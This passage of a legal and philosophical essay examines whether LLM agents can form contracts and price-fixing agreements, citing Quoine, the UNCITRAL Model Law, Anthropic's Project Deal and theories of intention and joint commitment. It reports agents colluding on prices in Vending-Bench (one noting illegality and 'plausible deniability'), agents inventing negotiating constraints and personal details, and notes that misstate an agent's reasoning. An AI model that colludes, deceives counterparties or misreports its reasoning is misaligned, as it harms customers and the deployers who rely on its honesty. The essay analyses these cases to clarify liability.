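### Words and conduct, not private thoughts

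Courts in common-law countries mostly use an *objective theory of assent*. They ask what each party's words and conduct would have meant to a reasonable person in the other party's position, and ignore what either party privately thought. The drafters' comments on the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for American states, quote a standard definition of agreement as "a manifestation of mutual assent" by two or more persons.

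In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case from 1871, a farmer gave a racehorse trainer's manager a sample of new oats. The trainer agreed to buy the oats but later refused them because he had wanted old ones. The judges held that his mistake about the oats' age did not release him from the deal, even if the farmer had noticed it. He would be released only if the farmer knew that the trainer thought he was being *promised* old oats. The judges ordered a new trial because the jury might not have understood this distinction.

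The Singapore Court of Appeal gave the practical reason for this approach in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a case about trades between computer programs. If people could escape a contract by pointing to their own private beliefs, nobody could safely rely on one. Some legal systems start instead from what the parties actually intended, though they rarely let anyone go back on what they appeared to agree to.

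The objective theory covers contracts made through machines fairly easily. In 1971 the English judge Lord Denning held that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by setting it up to take money, and that a customer accepts by putting money in. In 2007 another English court held insurers to policies that a shared computer system had issued automatically, even though the insurers did not yet know the policies existed. In both cases people had chosen the terms or the criteria in advance, whereas an LLM agent that generates its own offer has more latitude.

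### The electronic-transaction rules

Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". In the drafters' example, a carmaker's computer orders parts from a supplier, and the supplier's computer confirms the order and processes the shipment.

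The drafters still relied on human intention. They explain in their comments that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine", so it can come before the deal and need not refer to it. They call an electronic agent a tool with no will of its own, and hold whoever uses it generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that programs might learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and left the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened.

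The Act gives some protection to a person who makes a mistake when dealing with a program, such as ordering the wrong quantity. The person must promptly report the mistake, return what they received and not have benefited from it. If two firms' programs deal with each other and something goes wrong, the firms' contract terms and the ordinary law of mistake apply.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted an international counterpart, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024. According to the UN Information Service (2024), it covers machine-to-machine deals and the use of artificial intelligence. It is a template for national legislation and has no force until a country enacts it.

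UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with an official guide. Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it. This applies whether the system always responds in the same way or its output varies unpredictably. Article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act it is. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. These point to A and B, not to the company that developed their agents' model. The action is attributed to the user even if they did not know what the system was doing, and they cannot disown the result just because it was unexpected.

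The drafters avoided calling the systems "autonomous" or their output "decisions", because either word might suggest that a system has a will of its own. They also considered a rule for working out what a system's user knew or intended, but left the matter to judges, partly because legal requirements vary so much.

### Trades at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine*, the judges had to decide what someone knew about a deal made by software. On 13 April 2017 Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, changed several passwords but failed to make the matching changes to one of its programs. That program used prices from other exchanges to place most of the orders that kept the market active. Without it, the list of orders gradually emptied. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed money could no longer cover their loans, so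 it placed orders on their behalf to buy ether, a cryptocurrency, at the best available price.

The best available price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed its software to insert a default price of 10 bitcoin per ether if there were too few orders to calculate a price. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, normally worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

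The judges readily found that the programs had made contracts, even though neither side knew beforehand that the trades would happen or on what terms. Quoine's main defence was mistake. Like the trainer in *Smith v Hughes*, the two customers could escape the contracts only if the other side knew about their mistake, or ought to have known and had behaved unconscionably. B2C2's staff did not know about the trades until they were over.

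The four judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal's majority looked at the programmer's state of mind. Both programs were *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so their behaviour could be traced to what somebody had programmed them to do. The judges asked whether Boonen, when he programmed the default price, knew or had reason to know that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and meant to take advantage. They found that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. They also found that the customers were wrong about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. B2C2 won on the contract claim.

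The majority considered what Boonen knew both at the time of programming and afterwards. If he had discovered the problem before the trades and left the software running to exploit it, that knowledge would have counted against B2C2.

Lord Mance dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He thought the majority's test left out what normally matters most in a case of mistake, namely how the deal compares with the market at the time. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. The answer was easy, because at 6.15 the next morning Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, since nobody had shown that this would harm B2C2 or anyone else.

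The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade through programs and not bargained for a chance to review the results. This answer is reasonable for professional traders who know how their software works, but less convincing for agents whose behaviour nobody can predict in detail.

The decision leaves open how the law should treat such agents. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on the case, raises the question of whose mental state matters when a firm contracts through a non-deterministic system without human involvement at the time. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that might be said "to have a mind of its own". An LLM agent's message traces back to a developer who trained a general-purpose model and a deployer who wrote a short instruction, and probably neither of them thought about the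 particular deal. Lord Mance's test avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require anybody to have had the relevant thought in advance.

Article 8 of the Model Law, an optional provision, is closer to Lord Mance's test. It stops a party from relying on an automated act if the other side could not reasonably have expected the act and the party knew, or should have known, that the other side did not expect it. The *Quoine* trades might not have stood in a country that had enacted Article 8. However, parties can agree to exclude the rule, and the exchange's terms described completed orders as irreversible.

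### A bicycle for $65

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes agents that made real sales much less predictably. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings with each other. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and Anthropic gave each a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings, haggled in ordinary English, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, without checking with the employees before closing each one.

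In one negotiation, an agent for an employee called Rowan said it was looking for a bicycle and had up to $100 to spend. Celine's agent described a folding bike in need of repair and suggested around $75, but was open to discussion. Neither message was firm enough to be an offer. Rowan's agent then proposed $55, which was probably an offer. Celine's agent replaced it with a counter-offer of $65, which Rowan's agent accepted. If the sale was real, the contract was between Rowan and Celine, and it required Rowan to pay $65 and Celine to hand over the bike, although neither had seen the negotiation.

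The condition matters because Anthropic ran the market four times but carried out the trades from only one run; the other three were only for research. The same words in those three runs would not have obliged anyone to hand over a bicycle. Courts interpret words in context, so a transcript alone isn't enough to establish whether there was a contract, whether a person or software wrote it. Another pair of agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog for free. That was probably not a contract either, because nobody was to give anything in return.

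A contract is still binding when one side gets a poor price. In one run, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted for the same seller and sold the same broken bike to the same buyer for $38. If that had been the real run, Celine could not have cancelled the sale on the grounds that her agent negotiated badly.

Now suppose Rowan had told the agent not to pay more than $60. Under Article 7 of the Model Law, the $65 purchase would still be Rowan's act. Article 8 would probably not help, because $65 was less than the seller had first suggested and the seller had no reason to suspect an error. If the agent had agreed to pay $6,500, Rowan would have a good argument under Article 8, since any reasonable seller would suspect an error.

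The surprises that occurred in the experiment were milder. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. He probably could not have cancelled the purchase, because the seller had no reason to know about the other snowboard. Another employee, Mikaela, told her agent it could spend up to $5 on a gift for itself, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3, though Mikaela was legally the buyer. A third agent invented details about moving house. This did no harm, but if Celine's agent had invented a recent repair to the bicycle, Celine might have faced a claim for misrepresentation.

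Anthropic exaggerates when it concludes that legal frameworks for such transactions "simply don't exist yet". The experiment took place in San Francisco, and California has adopted the Uniform Act, whose drafters' comments expressly cover a sale between two private individuals. The law is much less settled about agents that exceed their instructions.

### Tool, agent or person

The law can treat such software in three main ways: as a tool, as an agent in the legal sense, or as a legal person, like a company.

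| | Tool | Agent with authority | Legal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is party to the sale | The user | The principal, meaning whoever gave the authority | The software |
| If the software exceeds its instructions | The user is usually bound | The principal is bound if the principal made it look authorised | The software is bound by its own deal |
| Whose knowledge counts | The user's or the programmer's | The agent's, which the law often treats as the principal's | The software's |
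| Who pays | The user | The principal | The software, if it has any money |

The Uniform Act and the Model Law both treat software as a tool. This gives sellers and buyers a simple rule, because they don't need to find out what instructions the other side's software had. This approach works less well when a legal rule depends on what a party knew, since a tool doesn't know anything and its user may not know what it has done.

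Agency law has well-developed rules for representatives who exceed their authority. Under these rules, Rowan's $60 limit would not matter if Rowan had led Celine to believe that the agent could spend more. The agent's announcement that it had $100 would not normally be enough, because a representative cannot create authority by claiming it. But Rowan might have given that impression by entering the agent in a market where everyone had that budget. However, agency law normally requires the representative to be a person. The Model Law does not change agency law, so an employee who uses a program at work may still be acting for the firm.

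Making the software a legal person would be a much bigger change. Celine would have a contract with the program and would need to know that it had $65. A deployer might also use a program with no assets to take risks that the deployer did not want to bear. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, considers this option. The commission called it "perhaps radical" and did not think it clear that any existing system was advanced enough, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. It expected interest in the idea to grow and noted that different kinds of legal person can have different rights and duties.

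Reformers are mostly working on narrower problems. The Law Commission published its paper to start a discussion and made no proposals in it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, consulted on liability for harm that AI causes. According to Bird & Bird's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes consultation on its Legal Statement*, the taskforce started from the position that AI has no legal personality in English law, and it left out contract law.

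The European Law Institute, a body that drafts model laws, adopted model rules in 2025 for digital assistants that make consumer contracts. A May 2026 draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), sets out terms for contracts between businesses, but the institute had not yet approved it. Standard terms can settle in advance which of the businesses that sign them bears the risk of an unexpected deal, but not what those businesses owe to customers who pay a fixed price.

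### From a binding sale to a price-fixing pact

Suppose A's agent orders 1,000 boxes from a supplier and, the same night, agrees on the high price with B's agent. A must pay for the boxes. It would be odd if A could disown the price agreement, which the same program made under the same instruction and which also made money for A. On this *symmetry argument*, a firm that accepts the benefits of its software's agreements must also accept the legal burdens.

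The wording of the law gives the argument some support. The Sherman Act's list of prohibited arrangements begins with "contract", and the agents' messages contain an offer and an acceptance. Article 10 of the Model Law also prevents a party from escaping the consequences of breaking a legal rule solely because it used an automated system.

These provisions can support the symmetry argument only by analogy. Article 10 removes an excuse, but a court must still find that the firm broke the rule. The Uniform Act leaves other law unchanged, so section 14 does not determine what counts as an agreement under the Sherman Act. UNCITRAL also separates attribution, which identifies the person behind an output, from liability, which other law determines.

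The usual reply is that the law can bind someone to a bargain without blaming them for it. Contract law holds A to the order for boxes mainly to protect the supplier, who relied on the order and could not see inside A's business. In a price-fixing pact between A and B, B needs no such protection because it took part and gained. The victims are the customers, who never relied on any promise between A and B. The consequences also differ, since under the order A only has to pay for boxes it receives, while a price-fixing conviction condemns the firm or individual for what they did and can bring a large fine for the firm and prison for an individual.

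*Quoine* supports this reply. The judges did not require human knowledge to find that the programs had formed contracts. When a legal rule did depend on knowledge, they looked for a person who had known and did not accept the program's output as a substitute. If a competition court did the same in the message case, it would find two firms that had told their agents to maximise profit and then did not monitor them. The result would be different under Lord Mance's test, because any reasonable manager who read the messages would recognise price fixing. But he proposed the test to take away an undeserved windfall, and punishing people for what they would have known if they had looked is a much bigger step.

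Contract law and competition law differ in the same way on unread messages. Section 15 of the Uniform Act allocates the risk of an unread message, so a message can count as received even if no individual is aware of it. In *Eturas*, however, a travel agency that did not know about the administrator's message was not liable, because liability under competition law depends on whether the firm knowingly took part.

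The reply is weaker where no punishment is involved. No one needs to be at fault for a court to order A and B to stop their agents from exchanging prices or to give back the extra profit. Both remedies are closer to what Lord Mance wanted in *Quoine* than to a criminal conviction. But section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement in civil claims as well as prosecutions, so a court could not order either remedy under it merely because the remedy seemed mild.

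The symmetry argument is therefore convincing about the parties' outward conduct. A and B should not be able to deny that the messages were theirs, or that one contained a proposal and the other an acceptance. But the argument does not establish the conscious commitment that American courts describe or the knowing cooperation that European courts require. Agency law might establish these, because it often treats a company as knowing what its sales manager knows. A court that extended this rule to software could find that B knew about the pact as soon as its agent accepted, but only if the agent could know or intend something.

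## Whether an artificial agent can intend an outcome

A court could attribute an agent's knowledge or intentions to its deployer only if the agent had any. This matters more in criminal cases, because prosecutors have to prove more about a defendant's state of mind than civil plaintiffs do.

### What prosecutors and plaintiffs have to prove

The main American authority on intent in price-fixing cases is the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co* (1978). Makers of gypsum board had been phoning competitors to check what price they were offering a particular customer. They said the calls helped them comply with a law on price discrimination and protected them from dishonest customers. The trial judge told the jury that if the calls had raised or stabilised prices, the law presumed that the companies had intended this.

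The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that instruction. Because intent is part of the criminal offence, a judge may not require jurors to presume it from an effect on prices, though they may infer it. If prices did rise, prosecutors need only prove that the defendant knew they probably would, not that the defendant wanted them to. Proving recklessness or negligence is not enough.

In a civil case, either an unlawful purpose or an anticompetitive effect is enough, so buyers can win without proving that anyone meant to raise prices, but they still have to prove an agreement. In a footnote, the Court distinguishes the intent to agree from the intent to achieve the agreement's purpose, and its discussion covers only the second.

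Intent makes little difference in the silent case. Even if the agents of A and B were both proved to have intended to keep prices high, human sellers who follow each other's prices often intend the same thing, and they don't violate section 1 unless they have agreed. In the message case, the intent to agree matters most, because anyone who knowingly agrees with a competitor on a high price almost certainly knows that prices will probably rise.

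### Intending, foreseeing and causing

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. He caused and foresaw both results, but he intended only the insurance payment. If the fire also spread to a shed that Bob didn't know about, he caused that damage without foreseeing it.

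Under the U.S. Supreme Court's standard for price fixing, knowing the probable result is enough, so the standard would cover something like Alice's car. An agent could therefore have the state of mind that prosecutors need to prove without intending, in the narrow sense, to raise prices.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, separate intended results from side effects by asking what the person would have done if the act had made no difference to the result. If Bob starts a fire to collect insurance and it also burns Alice's car, he intends the payout because he would not have started the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. The damage to the car is a side effect because he would have started the fire even if the car were going to burn for some other reason.

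Ward and colleagues turn this into a comparison between the chosen act and an alternative. Let U(a) be the value the agent expects from its act a, and U(a′) the value it expects from the alternative a′. Let U(a′ with o) be the value of the alternative if the outcome o were certain to follow from that as well. In the simplest case, the agent does a in order to bring about o if

U(a′) < U(a) ≤ U(a′ with o).

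The agent prefers a as things stand, but loses that preference once it can have o without doing a.

This simple version fails when an agent has several reasons for acting. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb to kill two people, and each death is worth 50 to him. If either person were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so the simple version implies that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for the smallest group of outcomes that would remove the agent's reason for acting if they were all going to happen anyway, and treat every outcome in that group as intended. Under this definition, Louis intended both deaths.

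Ward and colleagues add that an agent can't intend something it doesn't believe it can influence. They imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and gets a reward for viewing time. If a user falls asleep with the app running, the algorithm gets the reward but does not intend the user to keep "watching", because nothing it recommended made any difference.

These definitions require an agent to have preferences, expectations and alternatives, but they don't require it to be conscious. They distinguish aims from side effects in most ordinary examples, and researchers can test them, although a critic may object that they leave out something essential to human intention.

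### Would the agent still punish its rival?

Suppose that A and B can also charge a rock-bottom price, and that B has just undercut A. B will return to the high price next period only if A charges the rock-bottom price now, which would give A a profit of 2 this period. Otherwise B will keep its price low, and A will match it from the next period on. With a discount factor of 0.9, earning 6 in every later period is worth 54 today, and earning 4 is worth 36.

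| A's price this period | Value if B returns only after punishment | Value if B is certain to return |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-bottom | 2 + 54 = 56 | 2 + 54 = 56 |
| Low, matching B | 4 + 36 = 40 | 4 + 54 = 58 |
| High | 1 + 36 = 37 | 1 + 54 = 55 |

A profit-maximising agent will charge the rock-bottom price if only that will bring B back, but will match B's price if B is certain to return. Its rock-bottom price was therefore a means of bringing B back, so under the definition the agent intended that result.

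The choice of alternatives affects the answer. If A's only alternative were to keep its price high, the rock-bottom price would still be slightly better even if B were certain to return (56 compared with 55). Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the analyst choose which alternatives to consider, and in a trial the two sides would probably argue about that choice.

Ordinary price matching is harder to interpret. Suppose that matching B's low price is enough to bring B back, so matching is worth 58 to A. Staying high would be worth only 55 even if B were certain to return, so A would match anyway. But A may still have intended to bring B back. Matching also earns A an extra 3 this period, and A would lose its reason to match only if it were certain to get both benefits without matching. Both results count as intended, like the two deaths in the bomb example.

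An investigator who wants clear evidence of punishment should look for price cuts that go below the rival's price, because a seller that only wanted to protect its sales would have less reason to undercut the rival than to match it. The LLM agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment provided little such evidence, since they barely reacted to a rival's lower price.

### Fixed rules, learning agents and language models

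A program with a fixed rule might charge the rock-bottom price for one period whenever B undercuts. It would do this even if B were certain to come back, because it responds only to B's last price. The program does not intend to bring B back, but its programmer probably does. If she found out that B always came back anyway, she would have no reason to keep the rule.

A careless test could suggest otherwise. Suppose the rule is to keep charging the rock-bottom price until B's price is high. If researchers guarantee B's return by putting its price back up, the program stops charging that price, much as a thermostat stops heating a warm room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a purely behavioural test may attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems, and they consider it more suitable the more a system behaves like a rational agent. A better test would leave B's current price low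 and guarantee only that it will go back up later.

A trained Q-learning program also keeps punishing at first, because its table can't represent the fact that B will return anyway. If the program is still learning and sometimes tries matching instead, B's return without punishment will raise its estimate for matching from 40 towards 58. Once the estimate passes 56, the program will stop punishing. Whether the program intends B's return therefore depends on whether the test lets it keep learning.

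A program's training also matters. Ward and colleagues discuss programs that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the goal is to collect a coin. One program had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Getting the coin was evidently not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Programs that had trained with coins in various places went for the coin wherever it was. Similarly, a pricing program trained against only one kind of rival may continue a punishment that no longer achieves anything.

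Researchers can test whether an LLM agent intends an outcome by simply telling it that the outcome is certain. Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued when the user had mentioned an apple. On this test, GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana".

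Another of their examples shows how the test can mislead. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or may have put more weight on avoiding harm because of the mention.

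Telling A's agent that B is certain to return to the high price could have a similar side effect, because the agent might notice that it was taking part in collusion. Researchers would need a control in which they tell the agent only that B might return. If the agent stops punishing B in both versions, the change in its behaviour is poor evidence of intention.

In the message case, they could test whether B's agent would still write "agreed" if A were certain to raise its price whatever B replied. If not, B's agent probably accepted to get A to raise its price, and was not just imitating business correspondence. If it would, the reply may be just a polite habit. GPT-5.6 Sol might well pass this test for the $2.15 floor it proposed in Vending-Bench, even if it always meant to charge $2.14. It would have intended its rivals to keep to the floor without intending to do so itself. Whether two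 agents can share an intention is a separate question.

### What an agent's written reasons show

If a sales manager wrote a memo saying a price cut was meant to teach a competitor a lesson, a jury would probably believe it. LLM agents often write down their reasons too, but these are less reliable evidence.

An artificial agent's messages to other agents are especially doubtful evidence of what it intends. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) ran 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence. One agent had instructions to keep the cost down, and the other to maximise revenue. All the negotiations ended in agreement, but the agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. An agent that tells another it wants stable prices may likewise only be bargaining.

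An agent has less reason to mislead in its private notes, but those can be wrong too. In Jun Yeong Lee's experiments, some of the Gemini agents described a price as cooperative even though they had all chosen it before seeing any rival's price.

A plan that an agent writes before it acts is better evidence of intent, especially if changing the plan changes the act. When Fish and colleagues replaced their agents' plans, the agents' actions changed slightly.

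Written reasons are also more convincing when they fit a pattern of behaviour. In another experiment, Gervais and Nay asked an agent to build a working server 50 times, while they introduced problems such as missing software and corrupted files. The agent often referred to its earlier failures before trying something different. It sometimes gave up, but never switched to another goal. This is reasonable evidence that it was pursuing the goal in its instructions. It is weaker evidence that an agent can intend results nobody asked for, such as a price agreement it makes because its deployer told it to maximise profit. Other researchers also need to repeat the experiments, since the coding agent Claude Code designed, ran and first evaluated them with little human direction.

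The Vending-Bench agents' private reasoning is closer to the evidence a prosecutor would want. If a human manager had written Claude Fable 5's remarks about illegality and "plausible deniability", they would be strong evidence of knowing wrongdoing. Coming from an agent, they show that it had produced the relevant information before acting, but not that the information affected what it did. An expert could test for that effect by rerunning the agent with and without the remarks, much as Fish and colleagues tested the plans. Claude Opus 5.5's notes at least matched its conduct, since it rejected collusion in its reasoning and did not collude.

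### Whose intention should count?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would ascribe intentions to an artificial agent if this helped to predict its behaviour. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that we can understand some systems best by treating them as having beliefs and goals. For example, it is easier to predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win than by studying its code. On this view, behaviour is the main evidence of intention, and an agent's written reasons are useful if they improve the predictions.

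The philosopher John Searle argued that computers have at most derived intentionality, because any meaning their states seem to have comes from the people who designed them. Gervais and Nay reply that this makes little difference in law, since a corporation's intentions are derived from people too. They regard legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility. Courts would decide, for a particular legal purpose, whether to treat an agent's conduct as intentional, and would then hold the people or firms behind it responsible.

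Their approach uses five factors: how independently the system acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether it encourages people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. The first two have some bearing on whether A's agent intended to bring B back. The last two might make it useful for a court to assume intention, but they are not evidence of it. Being hard to explain, for example, does not make a program more likely to have intended a result.

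Christian List, another philosopher, went further in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), arguing that artificial systems can be intentional agents in much the same way as firms. On his account, an intentional agent has states that represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and it can act on both. A firm can meet these conditions through its reports, targets and decision procedures, even if no single employee shares all its aims. An LLM agent that tracks B's prices, has a profit target and changes its own price accordingly seems to meet them too. Behaviour is evidence of such states, and written plans may be part of them if they guide what the agent does.

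The comparison with firms is less helpful for legal responsibility. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that nonhuman legal persons, such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through people whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. When an American court convicts a corporation, it attributes an employee's state of mind to the company or combines what several employees knew. In the message case, no employee knew about the pact. List's argument may support the claim that the agents intended it, but a court would still have to extend the rules for employees to cover software.

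In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin think that current AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, but that this should not protect the people who use them from liability. Where a legal rule requires intention, they want courts to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. A plaintiff would not need to run behavioural tests, and the program's written reasons would matter mainly as evidence of what was foreseeable.

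They argue that the law often considers what a person actually thought in order to protect human liberty. If people could go to prison for remarks that others might reasonably take as threats, for example, some would be afraid to say harmless things. A program has no liberty to protect, and a strict rule will not frighten it into silence, but the rule may frighten its deployer. In *Gypsum*, the Court was concerned that businesspeople would avoid useful conduct close to the legal limit if they could be convicted without intent. Similarly, a firm might give up harmless pricing software if it could be convicted because a court presumed that the software had an intention. This concern is weaker for software that can make explicit price agreements, because such agreements are not close to the limit.

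The presumption might change the result of a civil suit over the message case. B's agent could foresee that A would raise its price after receiving the acceptance, so a court could presume that B's agent intended this and treat the exchange as an agreement. In the silent case, the presumption could establish an intention to keep prices high but not an agreement. In a criminal trial, both the presumption and a related proposal by Ayres and Balkin would conflict with the ruling in *Gypsum*. The proposal is to judge the people behind a program by whether they acted reasonably, even where the law normally requires knowledge or purpose. Failing to act reasonably is negligence, which the Supreme Court excluded. Ayres and Balkin's rules for civil liability are easier to reconcile with existing law.

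On the remaining view, only the intentions of the people who design or deploy an agent count, and the agent's behaviour and written reasons matter only as evidence of what those people wanted or knew. The majority in *Quoine* took a similar approach when it looked to the programmer's knowledge. A deployer who writes "punish any price cut" into the instructions gives direct evidence of intention, but one who writes "maximise profit" and never reads the logs does not, even if the agent's notes are incriminating.

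This is the safest view for criminal law, because it reserves punishment for people and firms that can be blamed. Gervais and Nay also oppose attributing criminal intent to AI systems. They suggest prosecuting deployers who consciously disregard a serious and unjustifiable risk, but that standard is recklessness, and applying it to price fixing would probably require a new offence. The doctrine of *wilful blindness* may help in some cases, because it allows a court to treat people as knowing something they strongly suspected and deliberately avoided confirming. A manager at B who suspected that the agent was making price agreements and switched off its logs could not safely plead ignorance.

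Test results may also make it easier to prove what a deployer knew. Suppose a manager knows how often Claude Opus 5 took part in cartels in Vending-Bench, but gives it the same instructions as in the test and lets it email competitors. If prices then rise, a jury could reasonably infer that the manager knew this would probably happen. The inference would be much weaker for Opus 5.5, given its better record.

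## Whether artificial agents can be morally bound to each other

An agreement between people usually creates obligations between them as well as coordinating their behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses Margaret Gilbert's example of Jack and Sue, who are walking together when Jack speeds up so much that Sue can't keep up. Sue may rebuke Jack or let him off, but a stranger who happened to be walking beside him could do neither. Philosophers call Jack's obligation *directed* because he owes it to Sue in particular.

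Promises also create directed obligations. We owe it to everyone not to harm them, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) points out, we owe a promised act only to the person we promised. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described that person as having temporary authority over what the promisor does.

If A's agent undercuts B in the silent case, B loses sales, as it would to any competitor. In the message case, A's agent has also gone back on its word, which between two people would be grounds for a further complaint. In their accounts of how people coordinate and commit themselves, the philosophers David Lewis, Michael Bratman, Gilbert and Thomas Scanlon disagree about when such a complaint arises.

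### Expectations without obligations

In *Convention* (1969), Lewis explained how people can coordinate without promising each other anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together and don't mind which of two restaurants they go to. If each expects the other to go to Luigi's, each has a reason to go there. On Lewis's definition, a pattern of behaviour in a recurring situation is a convention if

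1. everyone follows it,
2. everyone expects everyone else to follow it,
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions,
4. everyone prefers that all follow it, provided that at least all but one do, and
5. there is an incompatible pattern that everyone would prefer all to follow, provided that at least all but one did.

These facts must also be *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

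Silent learning agents follow a pattern, and their tables contain something like an expectation, since the estimate for undercutting is low only because the rival has responded to it before. But the agents don't have the preferences that Lewis's definition requires. The diners want each other to follow the pattern, whereas A always prefers that B charge the high price, even when A has just undercut B and the pattern requires B to retaliate. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places retaliation strategies outside Lewis's definition. The agents also lack common knowledge, because a table of past prices contains nothing about what the rival knows.

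The economist Robert Sugden has a broader account that includes such strategies. In it, each player cooperates, retaliates for a set number of rounds if the other defects, and accepts punishment for its own mistakes. The Q-learning programs in the 2020 pricing experiment behaved somewhat like this after a forced price cut. Other critics of Lewis, including Ken Binmore and Richard Moore, reject his requirement of common knowledge. The silent agents can therefore have a convention in a looser sense than Lewis's. In the message case, the proposal and reply make common knowledge easier to achieve, but they don't change A's preferences.

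A convention does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it. Gilbert objects that rational people could follow one of Lewis's conventions without thinking that anybody ought to. Lewis had argued that conventions tend to become norms, because a person who breaks one usually acts against both their own preferences and other people's, and can expect reproach. This argument works poorly for a convention of keeping prices high, since buyers would welcome A undercutting B.

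### Plans that fit together

Bratman explains acting together in terms of the intentions of the individuals involved. Asarnow, in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, sets out his conditions. Two agents who are both doing something are doing it together if

1. each intends that both do it, by way of both agents' intentions and of detailed plans that fit together,
2. each keeps this intention only while it believes that the other does, and each responds to what the other is doing, and
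3. all of this is common knowledge.

Two people who both intend to paint a house don't yet share an intention if one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. But people can share an intention and have different motives, as rival parties do when they pass a law together. So the fact that A's and B's agents each care only about their own firm's profit doesn't rule out a shared intention.

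The silent agents do not meet these conditions. Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, explains that people who act together regard each other as partners, not just as part of their circumstances. For a Q-learning program, B's price is only a circumstance. The program would learn the same thing from any process that responded with the same prices.

Bratman's conditions are meant to be sufficient for acting together, so agents that fail them might still do so in some other way. Asarnow argues that even agents who can't make long-term plans, such as small children and some animals, can act together. But the capacities Asarnow relies on include a "taste for sociality" and an understanding of what others believe and want, and a Q-learning program has neither. LLM agents can make plans and reason about a rival, but in the silent case neither agent can see the other's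 plans.

The messaging agents fit Bratman's conditions better. Suppose each writes that it will charge the high price as long as the other does, and then watches the other's price and adjusts its own. This behaviour meets the conditions, assuming the agents have intentions at all. A's agent can't decide B's price, but Bratman thinks people can intend a joint result if they can reasonably predict that the others will do their part.

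A price-fixing pact can also fail Bratman's conditions and still be an ordinary cartel. If two sales managers agreed on a price and then never looked at each other's prices again, they would not be responding to each other as Bratman requires, but a competition court would still find an agreement.

### Commitments that nobody can cancel alone

Gilbert thinks Bratman leaves out what Jack and Sue owe each other. On her account, people form a joint commitment when each openly expresses a readiness to be committed together with the others, and all of them know this. Each then owes the others its part and may rebuke them if they fail to do theirs. Nobody can withdraw or change the plan without the others' agreement. Gilbert says these obligations exist because the parties created the commitment together, and that they are not moral obligations.

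The silent agents don't express any such readiness. By posting a high price, A shows that it is willing to sell at that price, but not that it is willing to be bound to B. Even if A's agent posts the price to get B to follow, it can lower the price again without asking anybody.

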